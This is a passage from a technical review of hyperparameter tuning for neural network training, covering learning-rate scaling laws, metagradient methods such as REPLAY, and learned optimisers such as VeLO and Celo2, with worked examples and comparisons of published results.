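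µTransfer doesn't seem to have lost because of a smaller search budget. The fitting runs used about 13% more compute than the 12-billion-parameter target, counting active parameters times tokens. The larger target's proxy had 30 possible combinations of learning rate and initial weights, and if the team trained all of them for 200 billion tokens, that search used 2.7 times as much compute as the target.

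The successful transfers in earlier work don't contradict this result, because those experiments didn't compare µP with a fitted learning rate. *Tensor Programs V* used 467 proxy trials to choose settings for a single target model, then compared that model with OpenAI's published GPT-3. Mlodozeniec and colleagues ran 5,000 trials and used Complete(d)P on both sides of their comparison. These experiments support µP over copying settings unchanged, and show that transferred settings can be good. The Shanghai experiment is decent evidence that a single well-fitted learning rate can do at least as well as µP on a modern architecture. It's much weaker evidence that µP fails at scale, and nobody searched for the best learning rate at 12 billion parameters to see how close either method came.

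### Reducing the cost of the fit

A grid search for a scaling law uses much of its compute on clearly bad settings. *Efficiently Estimating Optimal Hyperparameter Scaling Laws through Power-Law Entropy Search* (Chen, Ament and colleagues, 2026) introduces Power-Law Entropy Search (PLES), which uses Bayesian optimisation to look for the run that will most improve the estimate of the law, rather than the one with the lowest loss.

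PLES fits a Gaussian process to the loss as a function of N, D and the learning rate. It draws many random functions that agree with the results so far and finds the best learning rate in each. Where the draws disagree, the best learning rate is still uncertain. A regression on these estimates gives the constants log c, α and β, along with a covariance matrix Σ that describes their uncertainty. PLES then scores each possible run by

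(log det Σ_before − log det Σ_after) / (N · D)^d

The numerator is the expected reduction in uncertainty. The denominator penalises runs that need more compute, and a larger d favours smaller models. The same covariance matrix also gives the uncertainty of the learning rate predicted for the target model, so the runs can stop once that uncertainty is small enough.

In tests against grid search and two other methods, PLES reached an accurate law with less than a tenth of the compute. In one test, which simulated training with a model fitted to Li and colleagues' records, PLES also found the right law for batch size, even though it chose its runs only to learn about the learning rate. Most of its runs used less than 6% of the compute of a run at the target size. But putting every run at the smallest size is a bad idea, at least in a grid search, because extending the line to large models magnifies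 small errors in its slope.

The test with real training runs was narrower. It covered models of 9.4 million to 600 million parameters, and Chen and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and set the data to 20 tokens per parameter. When D is always 20N, the power law reduces to a constant times N^(α + β), so this test can't separate the effect of data from that of model size, which is where Step Law and the Shanghai formula disagree.

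Jha, Onuţu and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs*, reduce the cost of a related law, which predicts the loss of a well-tuned model from its training compute C:

L = E + A · C^α

The search begins with the runs that need the least compute and gradually allows larger ones. A surrogate model predicts the losses of untrained configurations, and the method fits the law to the real and predicted losses together. In simulations on existing collections of runs, this took 10 to 100 times less compute than the alternatives. With 1% of the full grid's compute, the fitted law's predictions differed by about 1.6% on average from those of a law fitted to the whole grid, even at 10²⁹ operations, far beyond the data. With 10% of the compute, they differed by 0.06%. Both figures measure agreement with the full-grid law, which may itself be wrong at that scale. The method doesn't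 predict which learning rate to use, but a developer could use the predicted loss to notice that a large run is doing worse than a well-tuned one should.

### Continuing to train an existing model

Developers often train an existing model further on new data, which is called continued pretraining. Step Law doesn't directly apply because the model doesn't start from random weights. Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2026) handle this in *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* by estimating how much compute a model trained from scratch would have needed to reach the same loss on the new data.

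They first train proxies with 100 million and 500 million parameters from scratch on the new data. From these runs they fit the best learning rate and batch size as functions of the loss, and fit the loss as a function of compute, L(C) = L₀ + αC^(−γ). If the existing model starts with a loss of L_init on the new data, its equivalent compute is

C_pre = (α / (L_init − L₀))^(1/γ)

They add the compute planned for the new run to C_pre, predict the final loss from the total, and then calculate the settings. For a model with 8 billion parameters, C_pre was 7 × 10²⁰ operations and the planned run added 2.1 × 10²¹. They predicted a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 768 sequences.

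Compared with trying nine configurations on the full model, the search used 92% less compute for this model and 73% less for a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion parameters. But that baseline uses a lot of compute, and for the smaller model, the proxy search still took more than training the full model once.

The predicted settings also did only slightly better than most of the alternatives. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 51.3 on a set of standard tests, and three of the four variations scored 51.0 or 51.1. The fourth, with a learning rate ten times as high, scored 47.6. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the equivalent compute with the compute of the original pretraining, which for 6 trillion tokens is roughly 400 times as much, the average score fell by only 0.2. For the mixture-of-experts model, the paper reports an average of 57.9 in one table and 56.9 in another for the same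 predicted setting, a bigger difference than most of the gaps between settings. So the method reliably avoids bad settings, but these results are too close together to show that it finds the best ones. Its predictions for the 8-billion-parameter model also lay well outside the proxy grid, where the largest batch was 256 sequences and the lowest learning rate was 0.0001.

### When a formula doesn't help

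Preference tuning is harder to predict. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, from October 2026, examines two settings of DPO: the learning rate and β, which controls how the method balances fitting the preference data against staying close to the starting model. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the best and worst configurations differed by about 295 Elo points, which means the better model would win about 85% of comparisons. The whole benefit of DPO over the starting model was 176 points, and the worst configurations left the model worse than before.

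The best learning rate here rose with model size and then fell, which a power law can't fit because it always rises or always falls. The researchers drew a line through their five estimates only to describe them, and warn against using it to predict the best rate at other sizes. Rankings of nine shared configurations agreed fairly well between the two smallest models and among the three largest. Every correlation between the two groups was negative, so a configuration that did well on a small model tended to do badly on a large one.

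Validation loss was also a poor guide to the best configuration. On a scale where 0 is the best configuration and 1 the worst, the configurations with the lowest validation loss averaged 0.62 on tests of chat quality. The best settings also depended on the kind of test. At 4 billion parameters, the best learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁷ for chat and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for knowledge and reasoning.

Short runs of the target model worked better. After about 30% of training, the rank correlation between the configurations' interim and final results was between 0.63 and 0.90. At 4 billion parameters, the configuration leading at that point was also the best at the end, whereas the best configuration from the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst. Each configuration had only one training run, so some of these differences may be noise. The researchers recommend starting a small search from settings that worked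 for another model or dataset, and using partial runs to narrow down the candidates.

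## Computing gradients through the training run

The methods described so far can tune only a limited number of settings. The Apple team needed 5,000 trials to tune 79 of them. No such search could choose a separate weight for each of a million training examples, because each trial returns only one score, which does not show which weights helped and which hurt. The metagradient is the derivative of the trained model's score with respect to the meta-parameters. It shows which way to change each one and how strongly the score responds to a small change. It exists because training is a long sequence of differentiable steps, so the chain rule applies to the whole run.

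### A two-step example

Suppose the loss is x²/2, so its gradient is x. Training starts at x = 1 and takes two steps of size h. Each step multiplies x by 1 − h, so the final loss and its derivative are

f(h) = (1 − h)⁴ / 2

f′(h) = −2(1 − h)³

At h = 0.1 the final loss is 0.328 and its derivative is −1.458, so a larger step would reduce the loss. An outer loop with a step size of 0.1 moves h to 0.246, and the final loss falls to 0.162. The next outer step lowers the loss to 0.100.

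With 100 training steps, the derivative is −100(1 − h)¹⁹⁹. At h = 2.5 this equals 100 × 1.5¹⁹⁹, or about 10³⁷. The sign is right, since h is too large, but the same outer loop would change h by about 10³⁶. At h = 0.1 the derivative is only −0.00000008, and h would hardly change.

In this example, training itself diverges at h = 2.5, so the problem is obvious. In a neural network, the curvature of the loss changes from step to step, and the derivative can become useless while the loss still looks reasonable. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, trained a small network for 50 steps at many learning rates. At high rates, the derivative fluctuated wildly and no longer matched the overall trend of the loss. They therefore began with low learning rates and stopped the outer loop when the metagradient started to grow.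 (Evolution strategies, which estimate the slope from randomly perturbed runs, are an alternative for long runs.)

### Unrolling, implicit differentiation and truncation

Unrolling applies the chain rule to every training step. Let s_t be the state after t steps, meaning the weights and the optimiser's running averages, and let s_{t+1} = u_t(s_t, z) be one training step. The usual version, reverse mode, starts from the final score φ and works backwards. With a_t for the derivative of φ with respect to s_t,

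a_t = a_{t+1} · ∂u_t/∂s_t

∇f(z) = sum over t of a_{t+1} · ∂u_t/∂z

In the two-step example, a₂ = (1 − h)², and the second step contributes −(1 − h)³. Going back one step gives a₁ = (1 − h)³, and the first step also contributes −(1 − h)³. The sum is −2(1 − h)³, which matches the derivative above.

Reverse mode takes about the same compute for a million meta-parameters as for one, but it needs the training states in reverse order. With AdamW, a state holds three numbers per parameter. For a model with 1 billion parameters, that is 12 GB in 32-bit arithmetic, so storing the states for 1,000 steps takes 12 TB.

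Maclaurin and colleagues avoided storing the weights from every step by running gradient descent with momentum backwards, from the final weights to the first. They stored only the digits lost to rounding at each step, which took 200 times less memory at a momentum of 0.9. This let them optimise 800 learning rates for a 100-step training run on images of handwritten digits. However, the method needs a special number format and an optimiser that can run in reverse.

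Forward mode updates the derivatives of the weights during training, so it doesn't need to store earlier states. It keeps one derivative per weight for every meta-parameter, which makes it suitable for tuning a few learning rates but not a million data weights. *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2017) compared the two modes, and *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization Over Long Horizons* (2020) applied forward mode to long runs. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (2025) combines both modes in the most demanding parts of the calculation, which reduced memory use by up to a factor of ten and running time by up to 25%.

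Implicit differentiation ignores the path and uses only the end point. At a minimum of the training loss L, the gradient is zero, and it must remain zero when z changes slightly. Differentiating this condition gives

dθ/dz = −(∂²L/∂θ²)⁻¹ · ∂²L/∂θ∂z

For example, L = (θ − 1)²/2 + λθ²/2 has its minimum at θ = 1/(1 + λ). The second derivative is 1 + λ and the mixed derivative is θ, so dθ/dλ = −θ/(1 + λ) = −1/(1 + λ)², which matches direct differentiation. With a billion parameters, the matrix to invert has 10¹⁸ entries, so large models require approximations. Their training also seldom ends exactly at a minimum. The formula can't tune a learning rate either, because the learning rate doesn't appear in L. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021) extended the idea to learning rates and momentum with a further approximation.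 On a small dataset, its best configurations did about as well as those found by exact differentiation.

Truncation differentiates through only the last few steps and leaves out everything a meta-parameter did before them. In the two-step example, using only the second step gives half the true derivative. That would merely slow the outer loop down, but in a real run the sign can be wrong too, for instance when a training example helps only much later. Some methods truncate to a single step. If the training loss is a weighted sum of several losses L_j with weights w_j, one step gives

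∂φ/∂w_j = −η · ∇φ · ∇L_j

When φ is a validation loss, the outer loop raises w_j if the gradient of L_j points the same way as the gradient of φ. *AlignedHPO* (2026) computes this alignment for all the weights with one extra forward-mode pass. *When Losses Align* (2026) also uses gradients to tune the weights of pretraining losses, without a separate backward pass for each loss.

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, tested how much truncation matters. They learned weights for the training examples of a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would like them. They differentiated through either the whole 234-step run or one step at a time, using a pool of 30,000 examples. The single-step version did much worse, which they suggest explains some earlier failures of data weighting. DataRater, the network that rates training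 examples, also differentiates through only a few steps.

| Method | States stored for T steps | Error or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unrolling, reverse mode | T | exact, but memory grows with the run |
| Unrolling, forward mode | 1, plus derivatives for each meta-parameter | exact, but compute grows with the number of meta-parameters |
| Implicit differentiation | 1 | assumes a minimum and needs an approximate inverse |
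| Truncation to K steps | K | ignores earlier effects |

### REPLAY

In March 2025, Engstrom and colleagues published REPLAY, an algorithm that unrolls long runs exactly without storing every state. It saves a few states and recomputes the others by repeating parts of the run. This works only if training is deterministic, so the order of the data and all other random choices have to be the same each time. For T = 1,000 steps and k = 10, where k is a number the user chooses, it works as follows:

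1. Train for 1,000 steps and save every hundredth state.
2. Go back to state 900, repeat the steps from there and save every tenth state.
3. Go back to state 990, repeat the last ten steps and save every state.
4. Differentiate backwards through these ten steps, delete their states and do the same from state 980. When the last hundred steps are finished, continue from state 800.

REPLAY stores on the order of k log_k(T) states. With k = 10 and T = 1,000, that is 30 states instead of 1,000, or 360 GB instead of 12 TB for the model with 1 billion parameters. It uses as much compute as 1 + log_k(T) training runs, which is four in this case. With k = 2 it would store about 20 states but need 11 runs, and with k = 32 it would store about 64 and need three.

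The actual computing requirements are higher, because differentiating a training step means differentiating a gradient calculation, which takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass. The 2025 implementation also needed 32-bit arithmetic and couldn't use the specialised software that speeds up normal training.

### Metasmoothness

Exact metagradients turned out not to be enough. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training routines, many of the metagradients were infinite, and they were generally no use for optimisation. Gradient descent works well on a function that is β-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved:

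‖∇f(z) − ∇f(z′)‖ ≤ β ‖z − z′‖

A step of size 1/β then lowers f by at least ‖∇f(z)‖² / (2β). If β is huge, the only safe steps are tiny.

Nobody can check this condition for every z′, so the researchers used a rough test, which they call empirical metasmoothness. They pick a random direction v and a small distance ε, then train three models, with meta-parameters z, z + εv and z + 2εv. If θ⁰, θ¹ and θ² are the trained weights, the measure is

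S = sum over i of wᵢ · sign(θᵢ¹ − θᵢ⁰) · sign(θᵢ² − θᵢ¹)

where wᵢ is the share of parameter i in the total change from θ⁰ to θ². S is 1 if every parameter keeps moving in the same direction. If parameters that account for 90% of the change do so and the rest reverse, S is 0.8.

The researchers then tried a fixed list of changes to the training routine and kept those that raised S. For ResNet-9, an image classifier, making the network wider, normalising values before each activation function instead of after it, and scaling down the final output all helped. The smoothest versions lost only a little accuracy. S was a good predictor of how much the outer loop could change the loss. For Adam, they added a small constant under the square root in the update rule so that the derivative doesn't become extremely large when a gradient is close to zero.

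An experiment on sabotage gives some evidence that a result found on a smooth training routine can hold for an ordinary one. Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to alter 1,000 of 40,000 training images so that the trained classifier would do as badly as possible. With the smooth routine, its accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, whereas the best earlier attack lowered it by less than one point. The same images also lowered the accuracy of a classifier trained with a standard, non-smooth routine, from 92.8% to 82.6%.

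### What metagradient descent achieved

Metagradient descent repeatedly trains the model, computes the metagradient and adjusts the meta-parameters. To select data, Engstrom and colleagues represent a training set by how many copies it contains of each candidate example. These counts are whole numbers, so the loss has no derivative with respect to them. The researchers instead train on the current set and, at one late step, add every candidate with a weight of zero. The derivative of the loss on a set of target examples with respect to a candidate's weight estimates whether another copy of that candidate would raise or lower the loss. The outer loop then changes some counts by one, according to the derivative's sign.

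They tested this on DataComp-small, a competition to choose training data for a model that matches images with text. Entrants select from 12.8 million image-text pairs, and the organisers fix everything else, including the 3,125 training steps and the 38 tests. Metagradient descent beat the previous best method by about as much as that method had beaten random selection, even though broken web links had removed about a fifth of the pool. However, most of the tests come with their own training examples, which the researchers used as targets, so the method was selecting data for tasks very similar to the tests.

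In the second experiment, the researchers selected examples from a pool of 270,679 to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. LESS, an earlier method, selects examples by their estimated influence on the target task.

| Training data | BBH (reasoning) | MMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
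| All examples | 35.2% | 41.2% |
| Chosen by LESS | 35.2% | 41.8% |
| Chosen by metagradient descent | 36.7% | 42.5% |

BBH had only 920 test questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the gain on BBH could be luck. The gain on MMLU is more convincing because MMLU had 18,721 questions and a standard error of about 0.4. The method also began to overfit, which isn't surprising when it adjusts 270,679 counts to suit 23 target examples for BBH and 57 for MMLU.

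The third experiment tuned a learning-rate schedule for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Starting from a constant rate, 50 outer steps produced a schedule that matched the best of more than 1,000 from a grid search. This shows that REPLAY can tune settings that affect only the path of training, but the method is impractical for choosing a schedule. The outer steps must run one after another, while a grid search can run in parallel, and at four training runs per metagradient, 50 steps use as much compute as at least 200 runs. Engstrom and colleagues advise against using the method to tune a small number of settings.

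### The scale of computation and the scale of improvement

REPLAY can compute metagradients for models with billions of parameters and runs of thousands of steps, but the improvements in training come from metagradients computed over far fewer steps. On DataComp-small, the extra weights entered at step 2,800, so the derivative had to pass back through only the last 325 steps. For Gemma-2B, it passed back through the last 150. These metagradients are exact for a copy of an example added at that one step, but the method uses them to estimate the effect of adding the example throughout training.

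Some later work computes metagradients without trying to improve the model. *MAGIC* (2025) uses them to predict, almost exactly, how a model's outputs would change if some training examples were missing. It needs a separate pass through REPLAY for every output. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of passes by differentiating well-chosen combinations of outputs, and tests this on ResNet-9 and a language model with 92 million parameters. *GUILD* (2026) uses the same kind of calculation to choose demonstrations for training robots.

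Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, trained a language model to write training data for another model, rewarding each text according to the metagradient of its weight. In one experiment, the generator learned to paraphrase Wikipedia articles so that GPT-2, after training on them, had a QR code in its output weights. This showed impressive control over the model's weights, though it didn't make GPT-2 any better. They differentiated through as many as 96 steps of GPT-2's training, and longer stretches generally gave more stable results. For a larger target model, they could differentiate through only one step. The method worked with Adam as the inner optimiser but failed with plain gradient descent, even after they tried up to 14 learning rates.

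Driss and colleagues do report better models. They usually divide each run into ten segments, differentiate through one segment at a time and update the data weights after each. This gives ten times as many updates as differentiating through full runs with the same compute. When they trained on 155,577 human preferences, weighting the data lowered the loss on science, mathematics and programming questions from 0.663 to 0.557. Guessing gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.693, so the unweighted model was barely better than chance.

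They computed these metagradients on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, then used the weights learned at that size to train models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. Models trained with the weights beat those trained without them at every size, and no metagradients were computed at the larger sizes. The method takes a lot of compute for a small model. On a pool of 77,000 examples, it needed 58 GPU-hours before it beat all the data selection methods that use less compute. On some pools it overfitted the target examples, and the test loss rose again after the first few outer steps.

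The outer loop can optimize a score that works poorly as a training loss. Driss and colleagues wanted a reward model that ranks language models in the same order as human voters. Training directly on a smooth version of the rank correlation gave a correlation of 0.325, worse than the 0.541 from ordinary training. When they kept the ordinary training loss and used the rank correlation only in the outer loop, the correlation rose to 0.625.

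| Work | Model differentiated | Steps differentiated through | Largest model improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues, DataComp-small | image-text model | 325 | same model |
| Engstrom and colleagues, fine-tuning | 2 billion parameters, with LoRA | 150 | same model |
| Driss and colleagues | 0.5 billion parameters | about 40 to 234 | 7 billion parameters |

A pretraining run is far longer. At 4 million tokens per batch, the Shanghai team's 500-billion-token runs each took 125,000 steps. With k = 10, REPLAY would store only about 51 states for such a run, so memory isn't the main obstacle. But one metagradient would take as much compute as about six full runs, and none of these experiments shows that a derivative through 125,000 steps would be smooth enough to use. Computing metagradients on a small model and transferring the result looks more realistic for now.

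### The outer loop's own step size

Metagradient descent also has a step size that someone must choose. Maclaurin and colleagues used 0.04, for example, and the implicit method from 2021 used 0.05. Another loop could tune this number, but that loop would need its own step size, and so on.

In practice, the regress matters less when one number replaces many, because trying a few values for one outer learning rate is much easier than choosing 270,679 counts by hand. Driss and colleagues list an outer learning rate of 0.1 for all their weighting experiments, with two different outer optimisers, which suggests that it doesn't need retuning for every dataset. However, they don't report results for other values.

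Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Descent*, tested the regress directly by building the tower of loops. At the first level, the learning rate α changes after each training step by

α_new = α + κ · (g_now · g_before)

where the bracket is the dot product of the last two gradients. If they point the same way, α rises, and if they point in opposite directions, it falls. The next level adjusts κ by the same method, and so on upwards. This is truncation to a single step, so the tower needs little memory, and each level adds only a small, constant amount of time.

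On a small network for handwritten digits, plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 reached 77.5% accuracy. Adding one level, also starting at 0.01, raised this to 88.4%. The researchers then varied the starting step size, using the same value for every level. Each additional level let them start about ten times lower without harm, until the benefit levelled off after five or six levels. Extra levels helped only when the starting value was too small, and above 100, towers of every height failed. The two-step example behaves similarly, because a small h gives a usable derivative while a large h makes the derivative explode over a long run.

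So sensitivity falls at each level, at least on one small network trained for a single pass through its data, and a user of such a tower can start with a small step size. It's less clear that this carries over to metagradient descent on large models, where each extra level would mean differentiating through many training runs. The step size also isn't the only choice left. For Gemma-2B, Engstrom and colleagues had to choose the constant under Adam's square root, the step at which the extra weights enter and the share of counts to change each time. They also had to decide when to stop, with only 46 validation examples for BBH.

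## Learning the update rule itself

Chandra and colleagues' tower of loops adjusted the learning rate, but people still wrote the update rule. A learned optimiser replaces that rule with a small neural network. In meta-training, an outer loop trains this network on many short training runs. The network's weights then stay fixed, and a developer can use it in place of AdamW.

### What goes in and what comes out

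AdamW calculates each weight's step from two running averages, but learned optimisers use more information. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, list the 39 numbers that a standard design takes in for every weight. They include

- the weight itself and its current gradient
- three running averages of the gradient, covering roughly the last 10, 100 and 1,000 steps
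- a running average of the squared gradient, and the three gradient averages divided by its square root
- averages of squared gradients over the weight's row and column in its matrix
- 11 numbers that encode how many steps have passed.

The network passes these through two small hidden layers and outputs a direction d and a magnitude m. The weight then changes by

θ_new = θ_old − 0.001 · d · e^(0.001 · m)

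The average gradient divided by the square root of the average squared gradient is essentially Adam's step. The network could therefore roughly reproduce Adam by outputting that input unchanged, and meta-training searches for a better update rule.

The same network computes the update for every weight, so it can train a model of any size. The network has to be tiny, because training a model with 1.3 billion parameters requires evaluating it 1.3 billion times per step. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) describes a version with four units per hidden layer and fewer than 200 parameters. The extra averages take up memory, though. Training with Adam needs about three times the memory of the weights alone, and the paper's optimiser needs about five times. For 1.3 billion parameters in 32-bit arithmetic, that is 26 GB instead of 16 GB.

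### Meta-training and persistent evolution strategies

Meta-training repeats four steps:

1. Pick a task, such as a small image classifier with random starting weights.
2. Train the classifier with the current rule.
3. Record the loss, either at the end or averaged over the run.
4. Change the rule's weights so as to lower that loss.

The last step needs a metagradient, which is unreliable over long runs. Evolution strategies estimate it from losses alone. Let φ be the rule's weights and L(φ) the recorded loss. Draw a random perturbation ε with standard deviation σ, train once with φ + ε and once with φ − ε, and compute

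g = ε · [L(φ + ε) − L(φ − ε)] / (2σ²)

For example, if L(φ) = φ², φ = 1 and both ε and σ are 0.1, the two losses are 1.21 and 0.81. Then g = 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.02 = 2, which is the true derivative. The estimate from a single pair is usually noisy, so the outer loop averages many. The result is the slope of the loss averaged over nearby rules, which smooths out most sharp fluctuations. The method also doesn't need to store earlier training states.

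However, each pair takes two complete training runs. Updating the rule after every 50 steps within the same run would be quicker, but the estimate would leave out how earlier perturbations had changed the model. Persistent evolution strategies (PES), which Paul Vicol and colleagues introduced in 2021, corrects for this. It keeps each perturbed run going from one 50-step segment to the next, and multiplies the loss by the sum of all perturbations since the run began instead of only the latest one.

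The two-step example used earlier for metagradients shows why the perturbations should be summed. Suppose ε₁ perturbs the step size h in the first step and ε₂ perturbs it in the second. The final loss changes by about −(1 − h)³ · (ε₁ + ε₂). Multiplying this change by ε₂, averaging and dividing by σ² gives −(1 − h)³, which is half of the true derivative. Multiplying by ε₁ + ε₂ instead gives the full derivative, −2(1 − h)³.

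In a run of 2,000 steps, PES with 50-step segments can update the rule 40 times, while ordinary evolution strategies update it once. But PES is noisier late in the run, because a sum of 40 independent perturbations has 40 times the variance of one.

A rule also has to work on tasks it wasn't meta-trained on. Researchers therefore vary the meta-training tasks artificially, for instance by multiplying a model's starting weights by a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000. When Moudgil and colleagues left this out, the loss of a 30-million-parameter language model rose from 3.81 to 4.42.

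### VeLO

The largest attempt so far is Google's *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022). For each weight matrix, a larger network with a memory generates the tiny network that updates the individual weights. The larger network's inputs include the training loss and the fraction of the run completed. Meta-training took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months. The researchers used ordinary evolution strategies with complete runs because they wanted to minimise the final loss.

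VeLO has no learning rate to tune, and the user only specifies the number of training steps. Its updates grew larger at the start of training and smaller towards the end, like a warm-up and decay schedule, although nobody had programmed one. On all 83 small test tasks, it reached a lower training loss than Adam with a tuned learning rate. On more than 85% of them, a single VeLO run also beat NAdamW, a variant of Adam, tuned with 1,000 trials per task.

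Those tasks resembled the ones used in meta-training, and VeLO did much worse on large models. It did worse than a tuned Adam on an image model with 650 million parameters. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, its training was unstable and it did worse than an untuned Adafactor, an optimiser similar to Adam. Metz and colleagues put the limit on model size at about 500 million parameters, while Moudgil and colleagues put it at 600 million. VeLO also got worse as runs approached 200,000 steps. When it continued training a model that another optimiser had partly trained, the loss jumped immediately, which makes VeLO a poor choice for fine-tuning.

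Even the claim that VeLO needs no tuning is doubtful. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), an independent evaluation, found that VeLO's results depended heavily on the number of steps the user declared and that VeLO did not consistently beat untuned baselines.

### Celo2

Celo2, from February 2026, took 4.5 GPU-hours to meta-train. VeLO took about 650,000 times as many chip-hours, although the chips differ. Moudgil and colleagues used PES on four image-classification tasks, with images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels and runs of 100 to 2,000 steps.

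The main change is to normalise the network's output. If Δ is the output for a whole weight matrix, RMS(Δ) is its root-mean-square size and λ is the weight decay, the update is

θ_new = θ_old − η · Δ / RMS(Δ) − η · λ · θ_old

The network now determines only the direction of the step and how its size varies within the matrix, while the user sets the overall size through η. In a test without the other additions, normalising lowered the loss of the 30-million-parameter model from 3.96 to 3.81. Adding normalisation only after meta-training made the loss slightly worse, so it has to be in place while the network is learning.

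The full version also orthogonalises the update, as Muon does, before normalising it. Orthogonalising changes the update matrix so that it stretches inputs by about the same factor in every direction. AdamW updates the embeddings and biases instead.

Celo2 stably trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times the size of its meta-training tasks, and reached a lower loss than AdamW and VeLO. The researchers tried seven learning rates and three weight decays for Celo2. For AdamW, they started from published values from larger searches and tuned the weight decay further. However, AdamW's learning rate at 1.3 billion parameters was 0.0002, a tenth of the rate that worked well for Wen and colleagues at 1.2 billion. The two projects used different data and batch sizes, so the best rates could differ, but a tenfold gap suggests that the AdamW baseline was weak.

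The comparison with Muon is more informative, because one variant of Celo2 differs from Muon in a single respect. Muon orthogonalises a running average of the gradients, while the variant orthogonalises the learned network's output. On a model with 124 million parameters, the variant reached a final loss of 3.3559 and Muon reached 3.3564, after a search over ten learning rates for Muon. The difference of 0.0005 is far smaller than the variation between random seeds that Zhao and colleagues measured, so using the learned network made no measurable difference at this size. Standard Celo2 did worse, with a loss of 3.368.

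### Longer runs in meta-training

Huang and colleagues argue that meta-training wastes effort on the beginning of runs. Every run starts from random weights, so the rule is trained repeatedly on the first few hundred steps but rarely on the later ones, where it tends to fail. Their method, ELO, saves the state with the lowest loss from a run, and the next run has an 80% chance of continuing from a saved state. Runs can then last much longer than 2,000 steps. When the researchers raised the probability to 90%, the longest run passed 91,000 steps.

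A half-trained rule makes errors that build up over such long runs, so ELO begins by imitating an expert optimiser, either AdamW or Muon. At first the model follows the expert's steps, and the outer loop scores the learned rule on how closely it matches their direction and size. The weight on the expert then falls gradually to zero, and the ordinary training loss takes over as the score. Matching the direction mattered more than matching the size.

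With the old meta-training, a simple learned optimiser without orthogonalisation trained an image classifier to 32.1% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. With ELO, it reached 75.2%, while AdamW reached 74.0%. Applying ELO to Celo2 raised accuracy from 75.9% to 76.4% and took 6.4 hours on one H100 GPU.

In the language-model tests, the researchers tried seven learning rates for each optimiser and chose the weight decay using the 124-million-parameter model. The ELO version of Celo2 beat AdamW and Muon at 30 million and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion it beat AdamW, but Muon was best. The two wins over Muon are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers had used the 30-million-parameter model to choose the expert and the 124-million-parameter model to choose the resume probability. They say their learned optimisers transfer less well to other model sizes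 than good hand-designed ones do.

### An optimiser that sets its own scale

In October 2026, Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026) described an optimiser with a narrower task in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*. It stores the latest gradient and averages of older ones over successive spans of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps. For each group of up to 256 weights, a network with 37,389 parameters decides how much each average S_h should count:

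θ_new = θ_old − s · (a₁S₁ + a₂S₂ + … + a_H S_H)

The shares a_h are never negative and add up to one. The network also outputs the scale s, between 0 and 2, so there is no learning rate to tune. Meta-training took 0.87 GPU-hours on four tiny classification tasks and used backpropagation through 20 steps at a time instead of evolution strategies.

The standard version adds enough averages to cover the whole run. For a run of 250,000 steps, it stores 18 numbers per weight, compared with two for Adam, although six worked about as well in most tests.

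Choi and colleagues compared the learned optimiser with tuned versions of Adam, AdamW, momentum and AdEMAMix, but not Muon. None of the baselines lowered its learning rate during training, which probably put them at a disadvantage. The learned optimiser did best on a small version of the language model BERT, with a loss of 3.46 against 3.64 for Adam, though Adam still updated the embeddings and output layer. On a small GPT model, AdEMAMix was slightly better. On an image classifier, AdamW reached 33.5% accuracy and the learned optimiser 31.2%, but the search for AdamW's settings took 7.5 GPU-hours.

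The largest test was on BERT-Base, which has 110 million parameters. The learned optimiser and Adam both ended at a loss of 7.410, while the small BERT, with 4.4 million parameters, reached about 3.5. Neither BERT-Base run seems to have trained properly, so the tie is little evidence that the method scales.

### What the user has to set again

| Optimiser | Meta-training | Learning rate | Largest model tested | Result at that size |
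|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | 4,000 TPU-months | learned | 8 billion parameters | unstable, behind untuned Adafactor |
| Celo2 | 4.5 GPU-hours | set by the user | 1.3 billion | stable, ahead of AdamW |
| Celo2 with ELO | 6.4 GPU-hours | set by the user | 1.3 billion | ahead of AdamW, behind Muon |
| Choi and colleagues | 0.87 GPU-hours | learned | 110 million | same loss as Adam |

The two optimisers that worked at 1.3 billion parameters both leave the learning rate and its schedule to the user. Moudgil and colleagues think this is a large part of why these optimisers scale. Their previous optimiser, *Celo*, learned a schedule as well as an update rule, and they attribute its failure on large tasks to the learned schedule. This is plausible, because tiny tasks contain little information about the best step sizes for large models and long runs.

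VeLO's main attraction was that it needed no tuning, but Celo2's learning rate has to be set for each model size. The best value fell from 0.00046 at 30 million parameters to 0.0002 at 124 million and 0.00002 at 1.3 billion, so a developer has to search again at each size or find a way to predict it. Huang and colleagues suggest combining learned optimisers with µP. Another option is to use methods that adjust step sizes during the run.

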